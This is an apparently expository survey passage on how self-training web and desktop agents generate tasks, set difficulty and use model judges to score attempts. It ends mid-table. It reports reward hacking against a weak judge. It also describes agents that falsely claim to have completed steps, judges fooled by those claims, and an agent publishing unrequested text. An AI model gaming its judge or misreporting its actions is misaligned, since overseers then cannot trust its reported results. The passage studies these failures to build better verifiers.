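Claude 3 Sonnet browsed far better than either LLaVA agent, and its tasks and verdicts may have passed on some of that skill. These results alone therefore don't establish that an agent can learn from models that browse worse than it does. To test this, Zhou and colleagues reran the training with Qwen2VL-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, as both proposer and judge. As an agent, Qwen2VL-7B completed 7.5% of WebArena Easy, less than half of the 7B LLaVA agent's 18.0%. The LLaVA agent still rose to 23.1%, close to the 24.6% it reached with Claude.

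The result was similar on live sites. Qwen2VL-7B scored only 1.4% on WebVoyager, but the LLaVA agent improved from 14.9% to 21.7% there with Qwen2VL-7B's tasks and verdicts, and from 9.1% to 13.7% on the 85 other sites. With the larger Qwen2VL-72B as proposer and judge, the LLaVA agent reached 26.0% on WebArena Easy, slightly above the 23.9% that Qwen2VL-72B scored as an agent.

A poor browser can help because it never demonstrates anything in this loop. Every action in the new training data comes from the agent itself, and the judge only selects which attempts to imitate. Suppose that the agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts, and that the judge passes a share s of the real successes and a share f of the failures. The share of real successes among the attempts that training imitates is then

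ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

This is larger than p whenever s is larger than f (and p is neither 0 nor 1). If the agent succeeds 15% of the time and a mediocre judge passes 60% of successes and 20% of failures, about 35% of the imitated attempts are real successes. Selection more than doubles the share of successes, though most imitated attempts are still failures.

The formula also shows why the agent needed outside help to start. If p is 0, there are no successes for a judge to select. Newer open models can begin without demonstrations, but they still benefit from them. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking on live sites, a run without demonstrations improved but stayed about ten points behind a run that began by imitating 412 attempts by a stronger model. On hard tasks, the run without demonstrations gained 2.3 points, while the run with them gained 22.3. Both runs used an existing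 task collection and GPT-4.1 as the judge, so they did not test PAE. They do suggest that a stronger model's demonstrations help most where the agent's own successes are rare.

The Qwen2VL-7B result shows that a proposer and judge need not be good at browsing, which is the premise of PAE, but it doesn't show that they can be weaker than the agent in every way. LLaVA browsed better than Qwen2VL-7B only after imitating Claude. Before that, LLaVA-7B scored 0% on WebArena Easy and Qwen2VL-7B scored 7.5%. Zhou and colleagues also found that the Qwen2VL models failed mostly at the mechanics of operating pages, which LLaVA had learned from thousands of Claude's attempts. Qwen2VL-7B may therefore have understood the sites and tasks at least as well as the LLaVA agent it helped train.

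The evidence is also somewhat inconsistent. In its list of limitations, the PAE preprint says it uses proprietary models as judges because open models hallucinate too much to be reliable. The conference version omits this remark.

A later experiment on live sites shows that the concern was reasonable. When Yang and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge without training it to judge, the agent earned higher training rewards than in runs with better judges but ended with a substantially lower success rate on Online-Mind2Web. They call this reward hacking. An 8B judge trained on GPT-4.1's verdicts led to nearly the same final results as GPT-4.1, so the judge's small size was not the problem.

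The formula above can't capture this failure because it treats f as fixed. In practice, f can rise during training as the agent produces more of the failures that its judge mistakes for successes. PAE's runs with Qwen2VL-7B evidently did not reach that point. They used a different agent and a different training method from Yang and colleagues' runs, so we can't tell from the two studies which difference protected them.

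### Where judging and proposing become hard

PAE's judge scores only the outcome of an attempt. Zhou and colleagues also tested judging each step, which could give credit to good steps in failed attempts. On WebArena Easy, they asked Claude 3 Sonnet whether each step brought the agent closer to its goal, then trained the agent to imitate every approved step. The agent performed worse than it had before self-training.

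The step-by-step judge hallucinated more often and approved too much. Zhou and colleagues suggest that judging a step is much harder than judging an outcome. This makes sense, because judging a click halfway through an attempt requires knowing which route leads to the goal, which is most of what an agent needs to know to browse. Once the attempt is over, the evidence of whether it succeeded is often on the screen.

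They also tried replacing the judge with programs. Claude saw three examples of WebArena's checking functions and wrote a similar function for each proposed task. Unlike the people who wrote WebArena's checks, Claude had to guess what the correct final state would look like, so its functions often relied on invented success criteria, such as a web address that doesn't exist. No attempt can pass such a check, so most of the tasks became impossible to learn from. The agent again did worse than with the outcome judge.

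Proposing tasks has a similar weakness when the proposer knows little about the site. Given only the site's name, Claude wrote many map tasks that were too hard or impossible. One asked for the cinema closest to an address in Chicago and its current showtimes, but the map doesn't contain showtimes. Giving Claude screenshots of the site raised the agent's score on the map from 19.5% to 21.7%, a difference of only two or three tasks. Screenshots made almost no difference on the forum and the shop, where the test tasks were simple enough to guess from the site's name.

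The same weakness is much more damaging when an agent completes tasks by calling software tools instead of operating live websites. Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) tried PAE's recipe on such tasks in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, with Llama-3.1-8B as proposer, agent and judge. The agent's average success rate barely changed, from 12.0% to 12.9%. It rose from 20.3% to 27.6% on calculation tasks, where the tools' documentation contains nearly all the information the proposer needs, but fell from 2.5% to zero on airline customer service tasks.

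The paper attributes this pattern to the proposer writing tasks in the customer service settings without first looking at the database of bookings and orders. In 50 attempts inspected from the online-retail setting, many of the tasks were ambiguous or impossible, such as returning an order that doesn't exist. When the proposer explored the database first and supplied checking code with each task, self-training raised the average to 23.5%.

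PAE-style tasks were still useful when a stronger model attempted them. The 8B model reached an average of 30.1% by imitating Llama-3.1-70B's attempts at such tasks, with no judge involved. An untrained 8B model gained little from them when it had to attempt the tasks and judge the results itself. The web experiment with Qwen2VL-7B had several advantages over this one: the agent had already learned from Claude, the models knew many of the sites from their training, and the judge could usually see the outcome on the page.

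### How far to trust the gains

The most obvious objection to the WebVoyager scores is that Claude 3 Sonnet produced them. Claude was also the judge during training, so the agent might have learned to satisfy Claude instead of completing tasks. Zhou and colleagues checked this by having doctoral students examine 200 randomly chosen attempts per method. The students saw every screenshot and action, not just the last three screenshots. They disagreed with Claude on 8.6% of attempts:

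| | Claude: failure | Claude: success |
|---|---|---|
| **Human: failure** | 70.8% | 4.2% |
| **Human: success** | 4.4% | 20.6% |

The two kinds of error nearly cancel out. Claude passed 24.8% of attempts and the students passed 25.0%, and for individual agents the two success rates differed by 1.7 points on average. Claude's verdicts are therefore a good measure of an agent's overall success rate. The students' ratings also confirmed that PAE had improved the agents. Claude's verdicts are less accurate as a training signal, because about one in six of its passes (4.2 of every 24.8) went to a failed attempt.

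The run with Qwen2VL-7B is a further check, although Zhou and colleagues don't present it as one. Claude scored the WebVoyager test in that run but had no part in the self-training, and the agent still reached 21.7%, compared with 22.3% when Claude did take part. The gain therefore can't be explained much by agents learning to exploit Claude's particular blind spots, unless Qwen2VL-7B has the same ones. Scores also rose on WebArena Easy, where programs checked the results. Together, these results are good evidence that the agents improved, though by less than ten points in most of the tests.

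The evidence that the skills transfer to new websites is weaker. LLaVA first learned by imitating Claude's attempts on the same 85 additional sites that Zhou and colleagues describe as unseen, so the sites were new only to the self-training stage. Many also closely resemble WebVoyager sites, as eBay and Walmart resemble Amazon and Bing Maps resembles Google Maps. Comparing the agent before and after PAE is still fair, because its exposure to these sites was the same in both cases. The comparison shows that practice on Amazon can help on eBay, but it provides little evidence of how the agent would perform on an unfamiliar kind of website.

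Another limit of PAE is its fixed supply of tasks. The proposer writes 100,000 tasks for the WebVoyager sites, or 30,000 for WebArena, before self-training begins, and doesn't adjust them to what the agent later fails or masters. PAE's results show that an agent can improve by training on a large, varied set of tasks that doesn't adapt to it. But Zhou and colleagues did not compare this set with an adaptive one of the same size, so we can't tell from their results how much of WebRL's gain came from adaptation.

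A fixed task pool also keeps its impossible tasks, so the risk of false successes remains. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), which trains agents on rebuilt copies of websites, argues from its own comparison that uncheckable tasks and a model judge limit PAE's progress.

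## How are tasks kept feasible and at the right difficulty?

PAE's proposer was given only a map site's name, and some of the tasks it wrote, such as finding cinema showtimes, were impossible there. Later systems gather much more information about a site before they choose a task. Some explore the site and then write tasks about what they found. Others let a model act first and then work out which task its actions accomplished.

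Attempting a feasible task again teaches the agent little or nothing if it always completes the task or never does. A task that was too hard in the first round may also be too easy by the third, so the training loop needs some way to track what the agent can currently do.

### Exploring first

AgentEvolver, the tool-use system mentioned earlier, calls its task-writing stage self-questioning. Zhai and colleagues give an exploring model a short profile of the environment, which lists the things in it, their attributes and the operations it supports. The model then tries out actions at a high temperature, which makes its choices more random. It explores broadly for a few steps and then follows up whatever seemed promising. A language model reads the record of this exploration and writes a task and a reference solution made up of the exploration steps that complete the task. An agent replays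 the solution, and the system discards the task if the replay fails.

The exploring model finds a solution before the task is written, so the task can be well beyond the ability of the agent in training. The judge can also compare the agent's attempts with this reference solution. Replaying the solution exposes steps that don't work, but it is weaker evidence that the steps complete the task as worded.

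On Zhai and colleagues' two tool-use benchmarks, training only on generated tasks raised the average success rate of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 15.8% to 36.1%. Training on the benchmarks' own tasks raised it to 37.5%. The generated tasks worked better on one benchmark (23.2% against 16.1%) and worse on the other (49.0% against 58.8%). Training on a mixture of both kinds of task gave the best average, 43.6%.

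*AutoSurfer* (Faisal, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explores websites more systematically. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 lists simple actions a user could take on the home page, such as running a search or opening a menu, and the system tries them one at a time. When an action leads to a new page, the system adds that page to a queue, along with the path that led to it. Menu options are hidden until the menu opens, so when a click changes the page's appearance somewhat without leading to a new page, the model looks for options that have just appeared. In a list of forums, it follows at most two links, because forum pages work much alike.

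In AutoSurfer, GPT-4.1 can turn a connected exploration path into a task once the path reaches three actions. On WebArena's forum site, for example, AutoSurfer opened the list of forums, clicked the button for creating one, filled in a name and a description, and confirmed. It turned these five steps into the task of creating a new forum. An agent then attempts each task, using the exploration path as a hint. AutoSurfer discards the task if the agent fails or takes more than 30 steps.

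On the forum site, an agent that learned from the raw exploration paths completed 3 of 26 test tasks, while one that learned from the fresh attempts completed 9. Exploration paths contain detours, and AutoSurfer never scrolls while exploring. In one case, AutoSurfer had searched for a post about Spider-Man, edited it, commented on it and replied to a comment, but the resulting task was only to view the post's comments. The fresh attempt left out the editing and commenting.

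*SynWeaver* (Wang, Hao and Yang, 2026) maps a site with a crawler, a program that works through links, buttons and forms automatically. The crawler follows each branch to its end, then backs up to try the next one, and it counts pages that work the same way as one page. After filtering, the maps of WebArena's five sites contained 559 pages and 794 actions. Wang and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to describe these pages and predict what the actions do, and used it as the proposer. When they replaced it with Google's much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agent trained on the resulting data completed 40 of 226 test tasks instead of 45. The gap is small, but it suggests that knowing the site can make up for much weaker general ability in a proposer.

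SynWeaver often repairs an infeasible task instead of discarding it. For example, a task might concern a product review that doesn't exist, which soon becomes clear when a model attempts the task. A stronger model then rewrites the task to fit the site and removes or reorders earlier steps to match the new wording.

Exploration takes many page visits before any training starts, and Wang and colleagues report that their crawler is less reliable on sites with CAPTCHAs or strict limits on automated visits. AutoSurfer deliberately skips logging in, making payments and changing accounts. This is sensible for a program that clicks on everything it finds, but it leaves out tasks that users want help with.

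### Acting first and naming the task afterwards

*OS-Genesis* (2025) and *NNetNav* (2024) infer tasks from actions already taken on a site. OS-Genesis takes random actions, and a model compares the page before and after an action to infer a task the action could be part of. NNetNav has a language model explore for several steps and infers a task from the steps taken so far.

Labelling an action in hindsight guarantees a feasible task, as long as the label describes only what happened. If the agent has just sorted a forum by date, for example, "Sort this forum so that the newest posts come first" is a feasible task, and the agent's click is a correct demonstration of it. But OS-Genesis infers a larger goal from a single action. It might label the same click "Find the newest post about cycling that has more than 50 comments". Sorting by date is a reasonable step towards that goal, but the forum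 may have no such post. Faisal and colleagues criticise OS-Genesis because tasks inferred from one isolated action can be ambiguous or impossible.

Labels that stick closely to the actions can read like a list of clicks instead of something a person would ask for. Wang and colleagues find this in SynthAgent, a successor to OS-Genesis that rewrites the task as the attempt proceeds. Hindsight labelling also depends on where the actions lead. Random clicks miss options hidden in menus, and NNetNav's longer explorations contain a lot of repetition.

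The newer systems combine both approaches. AutoSurfer uses OS-Genesis's prompts to name tasks, but applies them to whole paths. SynWeaver infers tasks from single actions, as OS-Genesis does, but it picks the actions from its map and uses a model with knowledge of the site to infer the tasks.

### A comparison on the same test

Wang and colleagues compared training data from several of these systems on 226 WebArena tasks. They first trained Qwen3-VL-8B on SynWeaver's descriptions of pages and actions. Copies of this model then learned from each system's trajectories:

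| Training data | Tasks completed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 11.9% |
| Descriptions of pages and actions only | 32 | 14.2% |
| Descriptions + 1,000 NNetNav trajectories | 32 | 14.2% |
| Descriptions + all released NNetNav trajectories | 39 | 17.3% |
| Descriptions + 1,000 OS-Genesis trajectories | 36 | 15.9% |
| Descriptions + 822 SynWeaver trajectories | 45 | 19.9% |

After the model had learned from the descriptions, training it on 1,000 NNetNav trajectories did not increase the total number of tasks it solved. Those from OS-Genesis added four tasks, and SynWeaver's added thirteen. SynthAgent was the closest competitor, with 38 tasks solved after training on 1,000 trajectories and 42 after training on all its data.

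This doesn't show that exploring first beats acting first, because the datasets differ in other ways. SynWeaver's trajectories came from Gemini 3 models, while the rival datasets had been released earlier. In a better test, replacing only SynWeaver's map with a random walk lowered the result from 45 tasks to 35. Removing the final check and repair of trajectories lowered it to 33. Both systematic exploration and cleaning up the trajectories therefore seem to help.

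Faisal and colleagues found a similar ordering on 194 WebArena tasks with a different small model. The model had a success rate of 24.2% with AutoSurfer's data and 13.4% with OS-Genesis's. GPT-4.1, which produced AutoSurfer's trajectories, scored 25.8%.

### One dataset or repeated rounds

The last figure shows a limit of imitation training on a fixed dataset. AutoSurfer, SynWeaver, OS-Genesis and NNetNav each produce a dataset once, and an agent then learns to imitate it. The agent can approach the level of the model that made the demonstrations, but it cannot build on its own successes. Wang and colleagues list this among SynWeaver's limitations and suggest reinforcement learning to overcome it.

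AgentEvolver is closer to a loop, because its agent learns from its own attempts through reinforcement learning and its design allows task writing to continue as the agent improves. However, the results above come from training on fixed sets of generated tasks.

SAGE, a system for browser agents from Yang, Wang and colleagues' *Self-Guided Hierarchical Exploration for Generalist Foundation Model Web Agents*, writes new tasks in every round. It first explores a website much as AutoSurfer does, starting from the home page and recording which actions lead where. The first round's tasks come from this record alone. In later rounds, the proposer also uses the agent's results. It writes harder versions of tasks that the agent reliably completes, for instance by joining two into one, and easier versions of those it usually fails. For example, it can make "What is the price of the table which I bought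 yesterday?" easier by splitting it into two tasks, one to find out which table it was and one to look up its price, or drop one of the three conditions in a recipe search.

SAGE also keeps the first round's tasks in a separate store and continues to draw on them, so the agent keeps practising the basics. WebRL's replay buffer has a similar purpose, but it stores old successes rather than tasks for the agent to attempt again.

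### Why difficulty matters

GRPO can learn from a task only if some attempts in the group succeed and others fail. With n independent attempts and a success rate of p, the chance of such a mixed group is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

With eight attempts per task, this gives:

| Agent's success rate on the task | Chance of a mixed group | Attempts needed per mixed group, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 104 |
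| 5% | 34% | 24 |
| 30% | 94% | 8.5 |
| 50% | 99% | 8.1 |
| 95% | 34% | 24 |

The agent therefore needs about three times as many attempts to learn as much from a task it completes 5% of the time as from one it completes half the time. The same holds for a task it completes 95% of the time. The extra work is substantial on the web, where one attempt may take dozens of page loads.

Mixed groups also differ in how strong a training signal they provide. If a share q of a group passes, the average absolute advantage is 2√(q(1 − q)). This is 1 when half the attempts pass, 0.92 when 30% pass and 0.66 when one in eight passes. The curve is fairly flat in the middle, so a curriculum doesn't need a pass rate of exactly 50%.

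Hard tasks also make the judge's mistakes more damaging. Suppose a judge passes 90% of real successes and 5% of failures. If the agent completes a task half the time, 95% of the passes are real, but if it completes the task only 5% of the time, fewer than half are. A single pass in a group of eight attempts also gets an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for each pass when half the group succeeds. Training therefore most strongly reinforces the passes that are most likely to be false.

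Rejection fine-tuning has a milder version of the problem. It gets no training examples from tasks the agent always fails, and tasks the agent always completes train it to imitate what it already does.

None of this proves that 50% is the best target for long-term progress. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (Beechey, Yuen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training agents to operate phones, recommends tasks with a low but non-zero success rate. Its experiments use a small set of tasks hand-picked to fit this description, and they don't compare that set with easier or harder ones.

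### ACuRL, step by step

The clearest example of a loop that controls difficulty comes from desktop software. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (Xue, Liao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACuRL, which trains an agent to use a particular program from screenshots, with a mouse and keyboard. The paper tests ACuRL on three LibreOffice programs, Impress (presentations), Calc (spreadsheets) and Writer (word processing), and on Thunderbird (email), KAlgebra (algebra) and Celestia (astronomy).

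The agent first explores the program freely, and ACuRL records what it does and sees. The agent then pages through slides, texts and other files that Xue and colleagues collected from the web, without changing anything. These files make it easier to think of tasks than an empty program would. A spreadsheet of used cars, for example, can lead to tasks such as filtering by gearbox or sorting by price. OpenAI's GPT-5 writes 32 tasks for each set of documents. For KAlgebra, where suitable documents are hard to find, the agent only explores.

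Before training starts, GPT-5 writes a set of very simple tasks, each built around a basic operation in the program. These tasks serve only to measure the agent's starting ability, so that even the first batch of training tasks can take it into account.

ACuRL then goes through three rounds. In each of them, GPT-5 writes 256 tasks and the agent trains on them for 75 steps with a version of GRPO. Every step uses 16 tasks with eight attempts at each, and a model-based judge scores the attempts. At the end of the round, the agent makes eight more attempts at every task to measure its success rate. GPT-5 uses these rates, the old tasks and the exploration records to write the next batch:

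- If the agent succeeds more than 70% of the time (six or more of eight attempts), GPT-5 writes harder variants that need an additional skill or more steps.
- Between 30% and 70% (three to five successes), it keeps the main skills but varies the document, the purpose or the kind of user.
- Below 30% (two successes or fewer), it breaks the task into meaningful sub-tasks that practise the missing skills separately.

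In Calc, a typical first-round task is to give the header cells a light grey background. A second-round task is to copy all the cars with a manual gearbox to a new sheet. In the third round, one task is to sort a table by region in a specified order without mixing up its rows.

Eight attempts measure a task's difficulty only roughly. A task with a true success rate of 50% has about a 14% chance of landing in the hard group and the same chance of landing in the easy group. These errors probably do little harm, because the task is only somewhat harder or easier than intended. Measuring also takes fairly few attempts, 2,048 per round compared with 9,600 for training. WebRL's critic predicts difficulty without any attempts, but its predictions can be wrong in ways that attempts would reveal.

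### Were the tasks valid, and did they get harder?

Xue and colleagues had reviewers check 144 tasks, sampled evenly from the three rounds and six programs. The reviewers judged 136 (94%) to be meaningful and feasible. The other eight were ambiguous, lacked necessary information or needed a function the program doesn't have. At this rate, about 14 of the 256 tasks in a round would be invalid, which is a good result for a system that doesn't replay a reference solution for each task.

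The instructions and the agent's attempts both became longer from round to round. Xue and colleagues take this as a sign that the tasks became more complex, and their examples support this. But the length of the attempts is weak evidence, because it could partly reflect the step limit, which rose from 15 in the first round to 20 and then 25. A more direct test would be to have the untrained agent attempt tasks from all three rounds under the same limit.

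### What the agents gained

Xue and colleagues trained two small open models separately on each program and tested them on existing benchmarks, almost entirely with rule-based checks. Each cell gives the success rate before training and after three rounds on that program:

| Program (number of test tasks) | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Impress (107) | 31.1% → 40.7% | 27.0% → 39.2% |
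| Calc (107) | 6.5% → 9.0% | 15.3% → 24.2% |
| Writer (83) | 15.7% → 22.5% | 18.9% → 30.1% |
| Thunderbird (15) | 35.5% → 57.8% | 51.1% → 80.0% |
| KAlgebra (31) | 10.8% → 28.0% | 9.7% → 26.9% |
| Celestia (33) | 17.2% → 24.2% | 10.1% → 18.2% |

The gains range from about 3 to 29 points. The largest, on Thunderbird, is the least informative because Thunderbird has only 15 test tasks, so 29 points is about four tasks. Qwen3-VL-8B also improved by 11 to 18 points on Thunderbird when it trained on any of the other five programs instead, so much of the gain doesn't depend on practice with email. The gains of about 10 and 12 points on Impress are more reliable.

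GPT-5's abilities don't seem to account for much of this. After one round, the agent reached 29.5% on Impress with tasks written by Qwen3-VL-8B and 30.8% with tasks written by GPT-5. UI-TARS can operate the programs but follows instructions too poorly to write usable tasks.

### Tests for forgetting

ACuRL has neither of WebRL's two defences against forgetting. Its runs use no KL penalty, and the agent trains only on fresh attempts. Xue and colleagues still report no catastrophic forgetting. In every case, the agents' average score across all six programs was higher after training on one of them, though some individual scores fell. For example, after training on Thunderbird, Qwen3-VL-8B dropped from 15.3% to 11.8% on Calc, a difference of about four tasks.

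In a harder test, Qwen3-VL-8B trained on several programs in sequence. It scored 39.2% on Impress after training on that program and still scored 37.3% after training on four others. Its average over the six programs rose from 22.0% to 31.7%.

UI-TARS did worse than its average suggests. Training on Impress raised its score there from 31.1% to 40.7%, but after further training on KAlgebra and Calc the score fell to 33.9%, a loss of about 70% of the gain. Its average over the six programs still kept rising, from 23.9% to 25.9%, and an 11-point rise on Thunderbird helped offset the loss. The average gives every program the same weight, so Thunderbird's 15 tasks count as much as the 107 for Impress.

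Xue and colleagues also found that training left around 80% of the model's weights practically unchanged, which they think helps explain why the agents retained so much. They may be right, but the training was also short, with only three rounds on one program. WebRL's agent, trained without the two defences, lost all its gains over eight rounds.

### Does adapting the difficulty help?

The WebRL experiments left open whether new tasks help because they match the agent's ability or just because they are new. Xue and colleagues separated the two for UI-TARS on Impress, where the untrained model scored 31.1%:

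| Tasks used | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks, adapted to the agent's results | 34.2% | 38.8% | 40.7% |
| New tasks, written without seeing the results | 29.8% | 33.6% | 36.4% |
| The first round's tasks throughout | 34.2% | 34.0% | 32.6% |

When the agent trained on the same 256 tasks throughout, it made no further progress and its performance eventually declined. By the end it had practised each task about 14 times on average, and Xue and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. Training on new tasks chosen without regard to the agent's results still led to steady improvement after a poor first round. Adapting the tasks to those results raised the final score by another 4.3 points, equivalent to between four and five test tasks.

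This comparison isolates the effect of the curriculum, but only for one model and one program. The advantage of adapted tasks was 4.4 points after the first round, 5.2 after the second and 4.3 after the third. Most of the benefit may therefore come from matching the tasks to the agent's ability once, at the start, and later adjustments may do little more than maintain the lead.

Yang and colleagues found similar evidence on the web when they ran SAGE with a proposer that used only the initial exploration and got no feedback on the agent's performance. On a set of WebArena tasks, this lowered the success rate from 27.1% to 24.5% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 39.7% to 35.5% for a 32-billion-parameter one. Even without this feedback, the larger model trained with SAGE beat the same model trained with PAE, which scored 31.5%. That remaining lead can't be attributed entirely to the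 exploration, because SAGE also differs from PAE in how it searches for successful actions and learns from them.

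## Who decides whether an attempt succeeded?

A loop that matches tasks to the agent's success rate has to measure that rate, and ACuRL measured it with the same judge that set the rewards. If the judge passes failed attempts, training reinforces the failures. The task also appears easier than it is, so the proposer generates a harder one.

*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the rewards for such agents into three tiers: hand-written rules, verdicts from a prompted language model, and scores from a model trained to judge. Agents that generate thousands of their own tasks usually rely on a model's verdict or score.

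### Prompted judges on web tasks

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 attempts by four models at tasks from five web benchmarks, including WebArena. Six web-agent researchers labelled the attempts. A second person also labelled some of them, and the two agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

The labels made it possible to measure each judge's precision (the share of its passes that are real successes) and recall (the share of real successes that it passes). The most precise of the 12 judges was GPT-4o with a simple prompt and the accessibility tree of the final page. It had 69.8% precision and 83.1% recall, so about three in ten of the attempts it passed were failures.

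The benchmarks' own rule-based checks made the opposite mistake. Their precision was 83.8%, but their recall was only 55.9%, because they reject correct answers in an unexpected form. One WebArena check accepts only "Acadia National Park" and fails an agent that gives the same answer in a full sentence. Both kinds of error can distort comparisons between agents. On WebArena, the experts counted 42.3% of GPT-4o's attempts as successes and 33.3% of those by Qwen2.5-VL, an open model. The success rates were 50.0% and 52.6% according to the GPT-4o judge, and 25.6% and 29.5% according to the rules, so both methods wrongly ranked Qwen2.5-VL first.

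Many of the judges' errors came from believing the agent. In one task, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened a product from the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge agreed. In another, the agent failed several times to apply a filter and then reported that it had. Judges also overlooked parts of the instruction, as when an agent put a box of cereal in the cart but never bought it. Giving the judge more information didn't reliably help. GPT-4o mini had 64.5% precision with the final screenshot alone and 62.1% with the accessibility tree added.

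Newer models still make mistakes of this kind. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tests judges on long computer-use tasks, including tasks outside the web. In one 195-step attempt, the agent published changelog text that nobody had requested. Claude Opus 4.7 was given the whole attempt and judged it successful.

### Judges that look for evidence

WebJudge, which Xue and colleagues built for Online-Mind2Web, splits the judging into three steps:

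1. A model lists the task's key points from the instruction alone. For a restaurant search these might be the location and the minimum rating.
2. It describes each screenshot and scores its relevance from 1 to 5. Only screenshots above a threshold go forward.
3. It decides between success and failure from the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions.

WebJudge selects screenshots to avoid two problems with earlier approaches. A judge that receives only the last screenshot misses filters set earlier, and a judge that receives all of them can exceed its context limit, since attempts by OpenAI's Operator agent often exceeded 100 screenshots. WebJudge also ignores the agent's final answer, because agents often claim things that didn't happen. As a result, when a task asks a question, WebJudge can confirm that the agent found the right page but can't easily tell whether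 the agent reported the right fact.

Using OpenAI's o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of attempts by six web agents. With the same model, WebVoyager's judge, which does use the final answer, agreed with people on 78.7%. For comparison, four of the six agents succeeded only about 30% of the time, so a judge that marked every attempt a failure would have agreed with people on about 70% of those agents' attempts.

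On the attempts in *AgentRewardBench*, the o4-mini version of WebJudge had 82.0% precision, close to that of the rules. This was partly because it was strict, accepting only 33.3% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's WebArena attempts as successes, while the experts accepted 55.1%.

Xue and colleagues trained WebJudge-7B, a small open model, to describe and score the screenshots, while a larger model still writes the key points and gives the verdict. This cut the calls to the larger model to two per attempt, and the verdicts agreed with people's 87.0% of the time. On the three agents whose attempts WebJudge-7B had not seen in training, agreement ranged from 84.3% to 87.3%. WebRL's judge, which is trained to give the verdict itself, was right about 80% of the time on WebRL's own five sites.

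CUAJudge extends WebJudge to desktop software and supplied the rewards in ACuRL. Xue and colleagues added a comparison of the program's state before and after the attempt, which is used in the final decision. CUAJudge must also assess each key point separately and cite the screenshots and actions that support each assessment. Its decisions matched human judgments 93% of the time. That result is from desktop tasks, which suit the before-and-after comparison particularly well because editing a slide, unlike looking up a price on a website, leaves a visible change.

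*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents the Universal Verifier, which searches for evidence more thoroughly on web tasks. It writes scoring criteria before it sees the attempt, because a model that writes and scores the criteria together tends to fit them to whatever the agent did. It then picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and scores the criteria twice, first from the action record and then with the screenshots, to expose claims that the screenshots don't support. A separate pass looks for side effects, such as buying a warranty along with the product.

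The verifier also scores process and outcome separately. An agent that finds the right product but can't get past a login page because it has no password can earn full marks for process and still fail on outcome. A training loop that rewards only outcomes would penalise everything this agent did, including finding the right product.

On 106 attempts at Online-Mind2Web tasks, the Universal Verifier marked 8% of failed attempts as successes, compared with 40% for WebJudge and 60% for WebVoyager's judge. On another 140 web attempts, its rate was only 1%, but its designer had tuned it on that set, so 8% is the better estimate. It rejected about three in ten real successes on both sets.

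WebJudge agreed with people on 64% of those 106 attempts, compared with 85.7% in its original test on the same benchmark. This test used a different agent (Fara-7B, a small model from Microsoft), different human raters and different guidelines. A judge's published accuracy therefore can't be assumed to hold for a new agent, even on familiar tasks.

Replacing the underlying model with the stronger GPT-5.2 mostly made the older judges stricter. On the 140 attempts, the share of failures that WebJudge passed fell from 22% to 7%, but the share of real successes it passed also fell, from 67% to 43%.

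The human labels aren't a fixed standard either. After annotators read the Universal Verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues take this to mean that people had missed failures. That is plausible, though a confidently worded argument may also persuade someone to change a correct verdict. Rosset and colleagues also rechecked 30 attempts that the *AgentRewardBench* experts had labelled successful, and counted eight as failures under their own guidelines.

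### Four votes that must agree

Another approach, which takes fewer resources, is to question the same judge several times. *ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025) trained agents for desktop and phone software with Qwen2.5-VL-32B as the judge. The model judged each attempt four times, with some randomness in its output, and the attempt earned a reward only if it passed every time. The judge received every screenshot but none of the agent's own comments.

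To test these choices, they measured several versions of the judge against human labels and then trained an agent with each. Training and testing used tasks in the Chrome browser, an email program and a video player:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Trained agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All screenshots, one verdict | 53.7% | 61.7% | 25.6% |
| The same, plus the agent's comments | 44.3% | 74.5% | 24.0% |
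| All screenshots, four verdicts that must agree | 61.5% | 51.1% | 27.2% |

The agent's comments led the judge to pass about 75% more failed attempts. Requiring an attempt to pass four times removed about 40% of the false passes and 17% of the true ones. If every successful attempt had the same chance of passing and the four verdicts were independent, recall would have dropped from 61.7% to 14%. It dropped only to 51.1%, so the judge mostly repeats its verdict on a given attempt, whether right or wrong.

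The more precise the judge, the higher its agent scored. The judge with the best recall produced the worst agent, which fits Yang and colleagues' view that false passes do more harm than missed successes. The evidence is weak, because the agents' scores differ by one to three points and scores in their main experiment varied by about a point between runs.

### Why false passes hurt weak agents most

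The earlier formula for the share of accepted attempts that are truly successful was ps / (ps + (1 − p)f), where p is the agent's success rate and s and f are the shares of successes and failures that the judge passes. Written as a ratio of real to false passes, it becomes

real : false = p/(1 − p) × s/f

The first factor depends on the agent and the second on the judge. A judge with s = 0.9 and f = 0.1 multiplies the agent's odds by nine. If the agent succeeds half the time (p = 0.5), the odds rise from 1 to 1 to 9 to 1, so 90% of its accepted attempts are successes. With p = 0.1, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 1 to 1, so half of the attempts the agent learns from are failures. With p = 0.02, only 16% of the accepted attempts are successes.

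For a weak agent, lowering f helps much more than raising s. At p = 0.1 and f = 0.1, raising s from 0.9 to 1 increases the share of passes that are real successes from 50% to only 53%. Halving f to 0.05 instead increases it to 67%. Even a judge that rejects half the successes can be useful. With s = 0.5 and f = 0.02, a thousand attempts yield 50 real passes and 18 false ones, compared with 90 of each at s = 0.9 and f = 0.1. However, the agent has to make more attempts to collect the same number of successes.

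The two sets of web attempts that Rosset and colleagues used show the effect in practice. Their published error rates imply that Fara-7B succeeded in about 57% of the 140 attempts and about 16% of the 106, and the formula then gives the share of passes that were real:

| Judge | Real share of passes, agent at 57% | Real share of passes, agent at 16% |
|---|---|---|
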